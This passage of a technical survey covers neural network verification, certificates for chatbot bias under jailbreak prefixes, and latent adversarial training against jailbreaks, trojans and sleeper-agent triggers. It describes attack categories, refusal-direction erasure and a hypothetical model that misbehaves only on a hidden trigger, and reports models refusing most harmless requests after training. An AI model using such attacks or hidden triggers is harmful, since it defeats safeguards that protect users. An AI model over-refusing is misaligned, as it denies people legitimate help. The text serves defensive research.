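The verifier turns both networks into one set of constraints, which existing tools can solve with small modifications. Cheng and colleagues' method is the case where g shares its early layers with f. In the general form, g can be a separate network, but the verifier must then start from the pixels and handle two complete networks.

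Xie and colleagues therefore used tiny networks. For traffic signs, the images had 16 by 16 pixels, the classifier had three hidden layers of 12 neurons each, and the specification network had three hidden layers of 5 neurons each. For each of ten signs, they proved that the classifier identifies the sign whenever the specification network detects it. For handwritten digits, the verifier found a counterexample to the same property in every case but one, where it ran out of time.

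The success on traffic signs is surprising, because the property covers every possible image, including pure noise, and nobody had trained the networks to satisfy it. Xie and colleagues believe the low resolution explains it. Another possible explanation is that some specification networks never output "yes", which would make the property true whatever the classifier does. One could test this by using the verifier to search for any image on which g outputs "yes", but Xie and colleagues do not mention such a check.

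A specification network can also restrict a property to realistic inputs. Xie and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder is usually bad at rebuilding images unlike its training data, so they required the property to hold only for images it rebuilt with little error. The verifier still found counterexamples, but the ones shown in the paper resemble digits, whereas those found without the restriction were often random noise.

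### What happens when the classifier misses the concept

A property that begins "if the classifier detects a bend" does not constrain the network on bends that the classifier misses. Suppose the classifier detects the bend in 900 of 1,000 photographs of right-hand bends, a miss rate of 10%. If all the activations lie in A, the proof rules out steering far left on those 900. If the network steers far left on 20 of the 1,000, all 20 errors must be among the 100 missed bends, where the error rate is 20%. The proof is still correct, but it guarantees only that the error rate on bends is no higher than the miss rate.

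Cheng and colleagues allow for misses, but their measure can make the guarantee look stronger than it is. They define γ as the probability that an image shows a bend and the classifier misses it, and they claim a statistical guarantee of 1 − γ. If 5% of all images show right-hand bends, a miss rate of 10% makes γ only 0.5%, so the guarantee is 99.5%. A classifier that always answers "no" would have a γ of 5% and a guarantee of 95%, although the proof would rule out nothing. Cheng and colleagues attach one condition, which is that the network must not steer far left on any training image whose bend the classifier misses. Even a classifier that always answers "no" meets this condition if the network never steers far left on a training bend. The miss rate itself is

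γ / (α + γ),

where α is the probability that an image shows a bend and the classifier detects it.

Measuring the miss rate requires labelled photographs of bends. As with generated images, the same photographs could be used to test the driving network directly, and 1,000 bends without an error would support a much lower limit on its error rate than the 10% from the proof. The proof still helps against an adversary, but only if the adversary cannot make the classifier miss the bend.

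Sharing layers makes this problem worse because the classifier and the rest of the driving network are likely to fail together. If glare keeps the early layers from detecting the bend, both receive the same misleading activation. That activation can lie well inside A, so the monitor may not help. Xie and colleagues recommend training a specification network on different data from the network under test, and preferably with a different architecture.

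Making the classifier output "yes" more readily reduces misses, but it will then also output "yes" for some left-hand bends, where steering left is correct, and the property becomes false. A stricter classifier makes the property easier to prove but increases the miss rate. A successful proof therefore means little unless the miss rate is reported with it.

Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, encountered the same problem when they scored networks on rules such as "red and octagonal implies stop sign". They pasted a small rectangle, coloured by class, into each traffic-sign image so that a network could classify the image from the rectangle alone. Networks that relied on such shortcuts could still score highly, because a rule counts as satisfied when the concepts in its condition are not detected.

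Their concept classifiers also varied in quality. On handwritten digits, the classifier for crossing strokes had an F1 score of 0.54 on one small network and 0.91 on a larger one. (F1 combines misses and false alarms, and a perfect classifier scores 1.) A classifier for "octagonal" trained on images of real roads could learn to detect the word STOP instead of the shape, because octagonal signs nearly always carry that word. Dankworth and colleagues therefore trained theirs on artificial signs with unusual combinations, such as a blue, diamond-shaped stop sign.

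### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model computes its label from named concept scores alone, so we know that the scores cause the decision. The part that turns scores into a label is often a single linear layer, which is easy to verify. For example, a verifier can check that a bird with a curved beak and a long tail never receives a certain label, whatever the other scores are.

However, the score named "curved beak" may not measure the curve of the beak. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) points out that a learned concept may differ from the intended one even when people have labelled the concept in the training images. It proposes linking each concept to example image parts that users can inspect. *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) ties each concept to a location in a medical image. Both papers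 use "verifiable" to mean that a person can inspect the evidence, not that a program has proved anything.

The scores are also open to attack. Sridhar studied a model that scores 312 attributes of birds and chooses among 15 species. In the ordinary model, moving the scores a distance of 0.46 was enough on average to change the label. A training method that rewards larger distances raised this to 14.3, while accuracy fell from 72.2% to 70.2%. The study's summary reports a distance of over 4,200 with a small loss of accuracy, but accuracy in that run was only 61.6%.

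The larger distance cannot be the shortest change that alters the label. Each score lies between 0 and 1, so two sets of 312 scores are at most √312 ≈ 17.7 apart. A model that is right 61.6% of the time on 15 species must assign more than one label, so from any starting point, some set with a different label is at most 17.7 away.

Sridhar also claims to prove that making attacks harder in concept space always makes them harder in pixel space. The Lipschitz bound gives only a minimum for the pixel change, and two minimums do not show which of the actual changes is larger. Consider a model with two pixels and two concept scores,

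h(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, 10x₂).

Its Lipschitz constant is L = 10. Changing the first score by 0.1 takes a pixel change of 0.1, but changing the second score by 0.2 takes a pixel change of only 0.02, so the larger concept change needs the smaller pixel change. Both cases satisfy the Lipschitz bound, which requires pixel changes of at least 0.01 for the first score and 0.02 for the second. The example also meets the theorem's other condition, that the model be locally invertible, so the theorem is false as stated.

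The claim needs a limit in the other direction as well. Suppose that an attacker can produce any concept change of size s with a pixel change of at most s/m. The smallest sufficient pixel change then lies between s/L and s/m. A concept change of size s₂ is certain to be harder to cause than one of size s₁ if

s₂/L > s₁/m.

In the example, m is 1 and L is 10, so the second concept change must be more than ten times as large as the first. Comparing two separately trained models requires L for the model with the larger distance and m for the other, because training can change how much a pixel change alters the scores.

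## Meanings of sentences as regions of embedding space

A chatbot that must not pose as a human has to recognise the question "Are you a robot?" however a user words it. Words cannot change by tiny amounts as pixels can, so verifiers work on *embeddings*, the vectors into which a language network first converts words or sentences. Training tends to give similar vectors to words or sentences with similar meanings. A verifier can therefore check the network over a continuous region of embeddings, if someone can find a region that contains the different wordings of the question.

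### A hull around the synonyms of each word

The *convex hull* of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages. To cover word substitutions, researchers form a hull around the embeddings of each word in the sentence and its synonyms. The input set contains every combination of one point from each word's hull.

Suppose each word's embedding has two numbers, and a tiny classifier scores a film review by calculating twice the first number minus the second for each word, then adding the results. If the total is positive, it classifies the review as favourable.

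| Word | Embedding | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| great | (1.2, 0.6) | 1.8 |
| good | (1.1, 0.2) | 2.0 |
| fine | (0.8, 0.4) | 1.2 |
| film | (0.1, 0.3) | −0.1 |
| movie | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.5 |

For the review "great film", the first hull is a triangle and the second is a line segment. A linear score reaches its minimum over a hull at a corner. The minimums here are 1.2 and −0.1, so the total is at least 1.1, and all six versions of the review are favourable. The reduction in work is much larger for longer texts. The earlier 20-word message has 95 trillion synonym versions but needs only 20 hulls with 100 corners in total.

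The hulls also contain vectors that belong to no word, such as (1.0, 0.5), halfway between "great" and "fine". These vectors don't affect the proof in this example because the network is linear, but a real network is not, and its worst score may lie between the words. The proof can then fail because of a vector that matches no possible sentence. A box is even looser than a hull. For example, the box around the three adjectives contains (0.8, 0.6), which contributes only 1.0, less than any of the three words.

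*NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) traces proofs about word substitution back to two papers from 2019. Jia and colleagues propagated interval bounds that covered all the substitutions, and Huang and colleagues used a convex hull. Both groups trained their networks, which had about 100,000 parameters, to keep the bounds tight. In 2023, Wang and colleagues also trained the embeddings to make the initial bounds narrower. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) builds synonym hulls for the tokens of modern language models to test sparse features. Ladner and Althoff note that verifiers cannot yet propagate such a set through a whole model.

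A list of synonyms can be wrong. It may pair "good" with "fine", which works in a film review but not in "a parking fine". Casadio and colleagues also point out that changing "good" to "best" can alter whether one sentence follows from another, which some of the verified networks had to judge. Using a hull for each position also leaves out paraphrases that reorder the sentence.

### A box around the paraphrases of a sentence

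Casadio and colleagues instead gave each whole sentence a single embedding. They built a region as follows:

1. They took a sentence and generated variants of it with typing errors, changed words or, using a language model, a new phrasing.
2. An encoder turned the sentence and each variant into a vector.
3. They recorded the lowest and highest value of each coordinate, which gives a box.
4. A verifier tried to prove that a classifier assigns the same label to every vector in the box.

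Suppose an encoder produces two numbers per sentence and gives these results:

"Are you a robot?" → (0.20, 0.70)

"Am I talking to a machine?" → (0.35, 0.60)

"Are you a real person?" → (0.25, 0.85)

In the box, the first number ranges from 0.20 to 0.35 and the second from 0.60 to 0.85. If the classifier reports an identity question whenever three times the first number plus the second exceeds 1, the property holds for the whole box, because the lowest value of that sum in the box is 3 × 0.20 + 0.60 = 1.2.

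Three new messages arrive. "Is this a chatbot?" lands at (0.30, 0.75), inside the box, so the proof covers it. "Is anyone human there?" lands at (0.40, 0.70), just outside the box, so the proof does not apply, though the classifier still labels it correctly. "Do you like robots?" lands at (0.22, 0.65), inside the box, but it does not ask about identity, so the proof guarantees that the classifier gets it wrong.

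Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch between a verified region and the sentences that fall in it the *embedding gap*. Most vectors in a region correspond to no sentence, some sentences with the right meaning lie outside it, and some with another meaning lie inside. People also cannot inspect a region by reading sentences from it, because no procedure turns an arbitrary embedding back into a sentence. An image generator, by contrast, turns a latent code into an image they can look at.

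### What the boxes captured

Casadio and colleagues used two collections of English sentences. One has 6,800 sentences, half of which call for a chatbot to disclose that it is a machine. The other has 2,917 questions, about half of which are medical questions that a cautious chatbot might decline to answer. The classifier takes 30 numbers per sentence and has one hidden layer of 128 neurons, with about 4,200 parameters in total. The smallest encoder they used has 22 million parameters. The proofs start from the encoder's output, so they do not cover the encoder.

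The table compares four kinds of region. "Proved" is the share of regions for which an incomplete verifier proved the property when the classifier had no special training. "Captured" is the share of new machine-generated variants of the training sentences that fall in at least one region, proved or not.

| Region | Identity questions: proved | Identity questions: captured | Medical questions: proved | Medical questions: captured |
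|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube extending 0.005 either side of a sentence | 88.7% | 2.0% | 97.9% | 0.1% |
| Cube extending 0.05 either side of a sentence | 0% | 38.5% | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| Box around variants of a sentence | 1.8% | 47.7% | 50.1% | 28.7% |
| One box around the whole class, trimmed to exclude other sentences | 0% | 50.9% | 0% | 37.1% |

The smallest cubes had high proof rates, but for medical questions all 989 together captured only 10 of 11,209 new variants. Making a cube ten times as wide in 30 dimensions multiplies its volume by 10³⁰, and almost all the proofs fail. The boxes around variants do better because they are wide only in the directions in which rewording moved the embedding. For medical questions, they captured about as many variants as the wider cubes, and the verifier proved ten times as many boxes as wider cubes.

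Casadio and colleagues also rotated the coordinates to align with the directions in which the embeddings vary most, which makes the boxes tighter. They then trained the classifier on the worst points an optimiser could find inside the boxes. With this training and a complete verifier, the share of boxes verified rose to 45% for identity questions and 82% for medical ones. α,β-CROWN verified 88% of the same medical boxes.

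The captured variants are an easy test because they come from the same training sentences as the boxes and were mostly made with the same kinds of change. A new user's phrasing may lie further away, and it falls outside a box if even one coordinate is out of range, as with the boxes around CLIP's vectors.

### Sentences with another meaning

In a second experiment, Casadio and colleagues added rewordings by Vicuna, an open chatbot with 13 billion parameters, and this time counted only proved boxes. In their best set-up, these boxes contained 70.6% of the variants of medical questions and 21.7% of the variants of identity questions. But most of the counted variants appear to have been used to build the boxes, and a box always contains the points used to build it. These percentages therefore mostly reflect how many boxes were proved, which was 73.5% for medical questions and 21.9% for identity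 questions.

The researchers looked for intruders by embedding variants of sentences from the opposite class. In the identity data, 101 of the 40,270 variants fell in a proved box, all of them in 3 of the 3,400 boxes. None of the 12,709 variants in the medical data fell in a proved box. One intruder was a variant of "Are you a chump?", which resembles an identity question in form.

These counts miss rewordings that changed the meaning of the original sentence. Vicuna turned a message asking whether the chatbot was human into "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks about identity. Two annotators checked 50 of Vicuna's rewordings in the identity data and judged the label wrong for 20% and 24% of them, though they often disagreed about which ones. The researchers asked Vicuna for five rewordings of each sentence. If a fifth of them change the label,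 independently of one another, about two-thirds of the boxes (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67) contain at least one sentence that does not belong there. Casadio and colleagues also tried discarding rewordings whose embeddings pointed in a different direction from the original's. This raised the share of boxes proved, but the filter relies on the same encoder whose ability to capture meaning is in question.

A larger encoder did not help. With a 2.7-billion-parameter encoder, the verifier proved only 25% of the medical boxes, because the variants lay much further apart and the boxes were far bigger.

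### A verified filter and its benchmark

Since verifiers cannot handle a whole language model, Casadio and colleagues propose placing the small classifier in front of one as a filter. If the classifier flags a message as an identity question, a fixed rule gives the answer and the message never reaches the language model. They also suggest using the proved boxes together with the classifier, but this would not catch any more messages, because the classifier is already proved to flag everything inside the boxes. The boxes are useful before deployment, when they give developers a guarantee that the filter will catch any wording whose embedding falls inside them.

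Training for provability also increases false alarms. It raised the share of identity questions that the classifier caught from 91.3% to 98.6%, but the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 95.7% to 85.0%. Casadio and colleagues accept some false alarms because refusing a harmless question is usually less serious than claiming to be human.

In 2024, they used this method to contribute safeNLP, the first text benchmark in the verification competition. In the 2026 results from Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN left none of the benchmark's properties undecided and refuted more than it proved, so computing power is no longer the obstacle for networks of this size. But each refutation gives a counterexample that is only a list of 30 numbers, and nobody can tell whether any message would produce them. The counterexamples may therefore include both real weaknesses of the classifier and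 points that no sentence maps to.

### Statistical certificates for large language models

Methods that only run the network can handle larger models. Casadio and colleagues list versions of randomised smoothing for text, which typically swap words at random and take a majority vote of the outputs. The largest classifiers covered by these methods had about a billion parameters, and each certificate took thousands of runs.

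For chatbots that write free text, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, bound how often the answers are acceptable when prompts come from a stated distribution. Their system, LLMCert-B, tests whether a model treats demographic groups differently:

1. It starts with a set of prompts that differ only in the group they mention, such as a request to continue a sentence about a man or a woman in some profession.
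2. It draws a random prefix from the chosen distribution and puts it in front of every prompt in the set.
3. It collects the model's answers, and a detector decides whether they show bias.
4. It repeats this with 50 prefixes and computes an interval that contains the true rate of unbiased results with 95% confidence.

The prefixes come from three distributions. The first consists of random tokens. The second mixes instructions from known *jailbreaks*, prompts people wrote to get around a model's safety training, and randomly changes some tokens. The third adds random noise to each number in a jailbreak's embeddings. The third method amounts to sampling from a box of embeddings instead of proving something about the whole box, and it requires access to the model's embeddings.

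The table gives average lower and upper bounds on the rate of unbiased results for 250 sentences about professions.

| Model | Random tokens | Mixed jailbreaks | Perturbed embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 0.93–1.00 | 0.90–0.99 | 0.73–0.89 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.92–1.00 | 0.22–0.42 | 0.30–0.52 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92–1.00 | 0.80–0.96 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.93–1.00 | 0.92–1.00 | not tested |

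These models date from 2023 and 2024, but the method does not depend on a model's size or design. It also found problems that a fixed test missed. GPT-4's results were unbiased 99.9% of the time with the main jailbreak in its original form, but the average lower bound fell to 0.80 with mixed jailbreaks.

The certificate bounds the rate of answers that the detector accepts, which may differ from the rate of answers that are fair. The detector agreed with human judgments of bias in 76% of cases, and a refusal to answer counts as unbiased.

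### Rare prompts and other distributions

A lower bound of 0.93 is the best that 50 samples can give. If all n results are unbiased, the lower bound p satisfies

pⁿ = 0.025,

which gives 0.93 for n = 50 and 0.9993 for n = 5,000. After 50 clean results, a model could therefore still be biased 7% of the time. Certifying a rate below one in a million would take about 3.7 million clean samples, and a service that handles a billion prompts a day could still produce a thousand bad answers daily at that rate.

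Rare bad prompts matter more when someone is searching for them. Suppose a model misbehaves only when the noise in each of 20 particular embedding coordinates lies in the top tenth of its range. A random sample lands in that region with probability 10⁻²⁰, so sampling will in practice never find it, but an optimiser might find it quickly. A deterministic proof over the same box would have to cover the region. Chaudhary and colleagues accordingly describe their certificates as covering average behaviour, not the worst case.

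A bound also doesn't cover prompts from another distribution. Mistral-7B did almost as well as possible with random tokens, but its average upper bound with mixed jailbreaks was only 0.42. A model can also do worse on prompts that look less hostile, so testing only the most hostile-looking distribution is not enough. On a separate set of 48 stereotypes about race, Vicuna-13B had average bounds of 0.92–1.00 with mixed jailbreaks, but 0.71–0.92 with random tokens.

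*Lumos* (2025) extends this kind of certificate to other properties and to conversations with several turns. One of its specifications generates multiple-choice questions from a database of drugs and diseases. Each question gives one disease that a randomly chosen drug treats and one for which doctors should not prescribe it, and the model must pick the drug from four options. The database supplies the correct answer, so the certificate needs no bias detector. But patients do not phrase their questions this way, so a high certified score does not bound the model's errors on questions from patients.

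*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* introduces *domain certification*, which limits a model's answers instead of sampling prompts. It is meant for systems with a narrow job, such as customer support bots, and bounds how easily an adversary can make the model produce text outside its intended field. Developers have to define that field, but they don't have to predict how attackers will word their prompts. The guarantee doesn't cover harmful answers within the field, such as a support bot promising a refund the company doesn't offer.

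## Latent adversarial training

*Adversarial training* is the usual way to correct misbehaviour that a developer can provoke. An optimiser searches for inputs on which a model misbehaves, and the developer then trains the model to respond better to them. This helps only with failures that some available input triggers. In *latent adversarial training*, the optimiser perturbs the model's activations instead of its input, so it may provoke a failure even when no one has found a prompt that causes it. The method has made models more robust in many experiments, and some researchers hope it can also support stronger assurances about untested inputs.

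### Failures that no training input can trigger

The idea goes back to an example by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, which Hubinger (2019) discusses in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. Checking two proposed factors takes one multiplication, but nobody in 2019 could find them, so no adversary could build the triggering input during training. Someone might still publish the factors once the model was in use.

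The same problem arises with any trigger that is easier to recognise than to produce. Hubinger also considers a model that waits for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In 2019 nobody knew whether such a proof existed, so an adversary could not show that a triggering input was possible. An adversary could show this for RSA-2048, because mathematicians know that the number is not prime.

Good behaviour on ordinary inputs is weaker evidence than it seems, as Hubinger shows with a short calculation. Suppose a model behaves acceptably on n inputs and then receives m new ones from the same source. If every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability of at least one failure among the new inputs is

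m / (m + n + 1).

With a million inputs before and a million after, this is about 50%. The formula also assumes that nothing distinguishes the new inputs from the old ones, which is false for a model that misbehaves only when it detects signs of real use.

Christiano proposed an easier job for the adversary. Instead of constructing an input, it may describe one, for example as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Such a description is a *pseudo-input*, and an overseer judges whether the model would misbehave on an input that fits it. Christiano set two conditions:

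1. It must still be easy enough for the model never to misbehave on any pseudo-input.
2. If the model misbehaves on some pseudo-input, the adversary must be able to find one easily.

The first condition excludes descriptions such as "an input that makes the model want to kill everyone". No model could behave acceptably on an input that fits this description, because the description already includes the failure.

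Hubinger replaces this strict exclusion with a weighted penalty for each pseudo-input: the probability that a real input fits its description, multiplied by the probability that the model misbehaves on such an input. If one input in a million fits the description and the model misbehaves on 90% of those, the penalty is 0.0000009. A contrived description adds almost nothing because real inputs will hardly ever fit it. The second probability is hard to estimate without an input to run. Hubinger gives this task to a strengthened version of the same model, at first with people involved, and expects success to depend heavily on tools for inspecting the model's internals.

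### Perturbed activations as pseudo-inputs

*Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022) suggested a version that needs no such estimate. If a model misbehaves when it sees the factors, some activation between the input and the output probably encodes whether the check passed. An adversary that can edit activations can change this one to indicate a pass without knowing the factors. The edited activation then serves as a pseudo-input, which roughly represents an input that would produce that activation. Running the remaining layers on it shows what the model would do, so nobody has to predict it.

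An adversary without limits could make a language model output any word by editing its last layer. No amount of training could prevent this, so the first of Christiano's conditions would fail. Jermyn suggests barring the adversary from the last few layers, letting it change perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer, and capping the size of each change.

Limits that are too tight violate the second condition instead. A commenter on Jermyn's post described a model in which one activation is very large when the factors appear and very small otherwise. A small change to that activation cannot make it large enough, so the adversary would have to find many small changes in earlier layers that together produce the large value. That might be as hard as factoring the number. The commenter proposed limiting the total size of the changes, so that the adversary could make one large change or many small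 ones.

Jermyn expects the method to fail on a model that has already learned robust deception, because such a model might scramble the relevant calculations so thoroughly that no adversary could find the switch. The adversary would have to find the switch earlier, while it is still simple.

### The objective and one training step

As before, let e be the early layers of the network and d the remaining ones, so that the output for an input x is d(e(x)). The *loss* is a number that grows as the output moves away from a given answer. In untargeted training, the adversary adds a perturbation δ to the activation and tries to make the loss on the desired answer y as large as possible. Training adjusts the weights to make this worst loss small:

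minimise over the weights: Σ max{ loss(d(e(x) + δ), y) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }.

The sum runs over the training examples, and the radius ε limits the length of the perturbation.

In targeted training, the adversary aims for a particular bad answer ỹ, such as compliance with a harmful request. It chooses

δ* = the δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε that makes loss(d(e(x) + δ), ỹ) smallest,

and training then adjusts the weights to reduce loss(d(e(x) + δ*), y).

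Suppose a model has only two activations, a₁ and a₂, and refuses a request whenever the score 3a₁ + 4a₂ is positive. A harmful request produces the activations (0.4, 0.2) and a score of 2, so the model refuses it. The adversary may move the activations by a distance of up to 0.5. The score falls fastest in the direction (−0.6, −0.8), so the best perturbation is (−0.3, −0.4). This moves the activations to (0.1, −0.2), where the score is −0.5, so the model complies.

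Training now raises the score at the perturbed activation. One step of gradient ascent with step size 1 changes the score to 3.1a₁ + 3.8a₂ + 1, which equals 0.55 at (0.1, −0.2). The minimum score over all perturbations of length 0.5 is also about 0.55, so the adversary can no longer obtain compliance.

The step can also make the model refuse harmless requests. One such request, with the activation (−0.1, −0.1), had a score of −0.7 before the step, and the model answered it. Its score is now 0.31, and the model refuses it. To prevent this, developers often mix ordinary requests into the training or penalise changes in the model's answers to them.

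In a real network no formula gives the best perturbation. The adversary usually searches by *projected gradient descent*: it moves δ a little in the direction that helps most, shortens δ if it has become longer than ε, and repeats. Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, describe one training step for an eight-billion-parameter model as follows:

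1. Run the model on a batch of examples. The adversary may perturb the embeddings and the activations at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30.
2. Improve the perturbations 16 times towards the unwanted answer, within a radius of 6.
3. Update the model 4 times towards the wanted answer while the perturbations are in place.

They stopped after 30 such steps, because the model then began to lose ability on ordinary tasks.

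### Trojans and attacks held back from training

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested whether the untargeted version protects against failures the developer has not anticipated. They wanted models to withstand new kinds of input, including the triggers of *trojans*, rather than attackers who can edit activations. A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden rule that someone implants through the training data, such as "call any image with this patch a fish".

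The image experiment used an everyday-photograph classifier that contained eight trojans. Four responded to a patch pasted into the image, and four to a natural feature that some photographs already contain. The researchers trained the classifier further on clean data with one of three kinds of perturbation: adversarial changes to the pixels, adversarial changes to a late layer's activations, or random changes to those activations. Finally, they tested it on the trojan triggers and on 18 kinds of attack not used in training.

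More robust classifiers often make more mistakes on ordinary images. Casper and colleagues therefore trained with many settings, plotted accuracy on ordinary images against robustness, and measured the area under the curve of the best trade-offs. Perturbing activations increased this area by 68% more than perturbing pixels did, both for the 18 attacks and for patch trojans, but by only 1.5% more for natural features. Training on pixel perturbations made most versions of the classifier more vulnerable to the 18 attacks.

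The gains were much smaller for text. For a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, the advantage was 1.1% against adversarial texts written by people and 1.0% against trojans. In this experiment, the comparison method perturbed word embeddings, because an optimiser cannot change tokens gradually.

For text generation, Casper and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-chat, an open chatbot by Meta, eight trojans that made it produce nonsense in response to a keyword. They then trained it on clean data from one of two collections. Perturbing activations removed the trojans better than perturbing embeddings with the first collection, but worse with the second. Under some settings, all three kinds of training strengthened a trojan, so the model produced the nonsense more readily. A developer who doesn't know the trigger cannot test for this and might conclude from the clean data that training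 had worked.

The choice of layer considerably affected the results. Casper and colleagues tried several and kept the one with the best ordinary and robust performance, which was near the end of the image classifier but near the beginning of the language models. Perturbing inputs involves no choice of layer, so part of the measured advantage may come from the extra tuning. Casper and colleagues also report that the method needed more configuration than ordinary adversarial training and that the size of a latent perturbation is hard to interpret.

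### Training against a specific harmful behaviour

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduced the targeted version described above. The adversary perturbed a chatbot's activations at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, each within its own radius, to make the chatbot comply with harmful requests. It could change activations only at token positions in the request, not in the answer. During the same training, a second adversary perturbed the embeddings.

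The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B. The first six rows show how often each kind of attack succeeded, according to an automatic grader. The last row shows accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Attack or test | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with both adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Another model rewords the request | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
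| Attacker supplies the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Optimised tokens, older method | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Optimised tokens, newer method | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples of compliance, plus optimised tokens | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| MMLU accuracy | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

Refusal training alone accounts for much of the improvement, but it made the model more vulnerable to rewording, and training with the adversaries corrected this. The remaining attack success rates may be overestimates, because Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the attacks the grader counted as successful had failed. They also jailbroke the model by hand with an innocent-looking question about history, so low success rates on six attacks did not mean that jailbreaks were hard to find.

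Latent adversarial training needs far less computation than R2D2, which trains a model against optimised strings of tokens. Sheshadri and colleagues compared the two on Llama-2-7B. Measured in passes through the network, R2D2 took 6,558 times as much computation as plain refusal training, while training with both adversaries took 9 times as much. The gap was smaller in GPU hours, where R2D2 used about 36 times as many as the latent version. The latent version matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure.

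Sheshadri and colleagues also tried to remove trojans without knowing the triggers. They took five models in which a secret keyword switched off refusals. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. With one keyword present, the average score was −7.0 originally, −1.3 after ordinary preference training, and 2.8 when training also perturbed the activations. With another keyword, the scores were −4.6, −4.3 and 0.0, respectively. Answers without the keyword were about as good with either kind of training.

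They suggest that this solves the problem of "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. The results support a narrower claim, because although the researchers did not know the trigger keywords, they knew that the hidden behaviour was compliance with harmful requests and had examples of harmful text. A targeted adversary has no ỹ to aim for if the trigger sets off an action that nobody has thought of.

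A third experiment tested whether training can remove dangerous knowledge. Several *unlearning* methods train a model to fail at questions about topics such as hazardous biology. Sheshadri and colleagues then retrained the unlearned models up to 20 times on the same two documents. The retraining recovered on average 74.7% of the lost performance in models unlearned without perturbed activations, and 59.9% in models unlearned with them. Two documents cannot teach that much biology, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

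### Side effects and rivals in 2025 and 2026

Merzouk and colleagues later found that perturbing activations during training can make a model refuse far too many harmless requests. Their original model refused 53% of harmless requests that look harmful, and a model that had undergone targeted latent adversarial training refused 99%. Sheshadri and colleagues had reported that their Llama-3 model complied with 99.8% of harmless requests, but another language model wrote those requests, and they were apparently easier to tell apart from harmful ones.

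Merzouk and colleagues' own method trains the model on 66 short statements from personality questionnaires instead of harmful requests. For a statement such as "I insult people", the desired answer is "I do not agree with this statement", and the adversary perturbs activations to make the model agree. After a few minutes of training on one graphics processor, almost none of six kinds of attack on Qwen3-8B succeeded, but the model also refused 66% of the harmless requests. On Llama-3-8B, the standard method was still slightly better against some attacks.

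It is unclear why learning to reject insults in a questionnaire would stop a model from explaining how to make drugs. Merzouk and colleagues suggest that both behaviors depend on the same structure in the activations. If so, training against an adversary that never aims at a harmful answer can still protect against some harmful prompts. But part of the effect is probably a general reluctance to answer, since the refusal rate on harmless requests rose by 13 percentage points.

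In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) studied how the training changes a model's activations. Earlier research had found that chatbots represent refusal mostly along one direction in their activations, and that removing the component along that direction makes the model comply. Abbas and colleagues calculated the differences between Llama-2-7B's activations for harmful and harmless requests. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in these differences after untargeted latent adversarial training, compared with 54% in the original model and 49% after training on perturbed embeddings.

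This concentration gives an attacker a clearer target. When the researchers erased each model's own refusal direction, the latently trained model still refused 16.9% of harmful requests, the original 20.4% and the embedding-trained model 38.1%. With 520 requests per model, the difference between the first two could be chance, but the embedding-trained model clearly did better. The latently trained model's direction was also the most effective against all three models.

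Training against perturbations within a fixed radius does not necessarily cover erasing a direction from an activation. For example, if an activation is (3, 1) and refusal lies along the first coordinate, erasing refusal gives (0, 1), which is a distance of 3 away. A model that withstands every perturbation of length up to 2 may fail there.

Another approach keeps the weights fixed and changes activations while the model runs. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) does this with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into a few active features. The method compares the features of a harmful request on its own with those of the same words inside a jailbreak, picks the features that shift consistently, and pushes them back at run time.

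On Llama-3.1-8B, this procedure was about as safe as latent adversarial training and preserved the model's other abilities much better. On three other models, latent adversarial training was safer, although it used about twice as much training data. The features matter only for choosing the correction. Once an operator has set the correction's strength, the procedure amounts to adding one constant vector to every activation, so it can succeed even if the features do not represent the model faithfully.

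### Whether surviving activation attacks limits what prompts can do

Casper and colleagues note that attacks on activations are a relaxation of attacks on inputs, and suggest that they may therefore help provide stronger assurances in high-stakes uses. The reasoning is that an adversary that can set the activations directly has more freedom than one that must find a prompt, so a model that withstands it should also withstand attacks through prompts.

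For this to hold, every harmful prompt must produce an activation within the radius ε of an activation used in the test. The optimiser must also find the worst perturbation within that radius. Neither premise has a proof. With both, the loss on any harmful prompt would be no greater than the loss that the optimiser found. With only the first, we know that

loss on a harmful prompt ≤ worst loss within the radius

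worst loss that the optimiser found ≤ worst loss within the radius.

Either loss can be the larger one when both are below the same bound, so a low loss in the attack does not limit the loss on the prompt.

The model with the hidden switch can violate either premise. Suppose its early layers set an activation a to 10 when the input contains the factors of RSA-2048 and to 0 otherwise, and the strength of the misbehaviour is

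max(0, a − 5).

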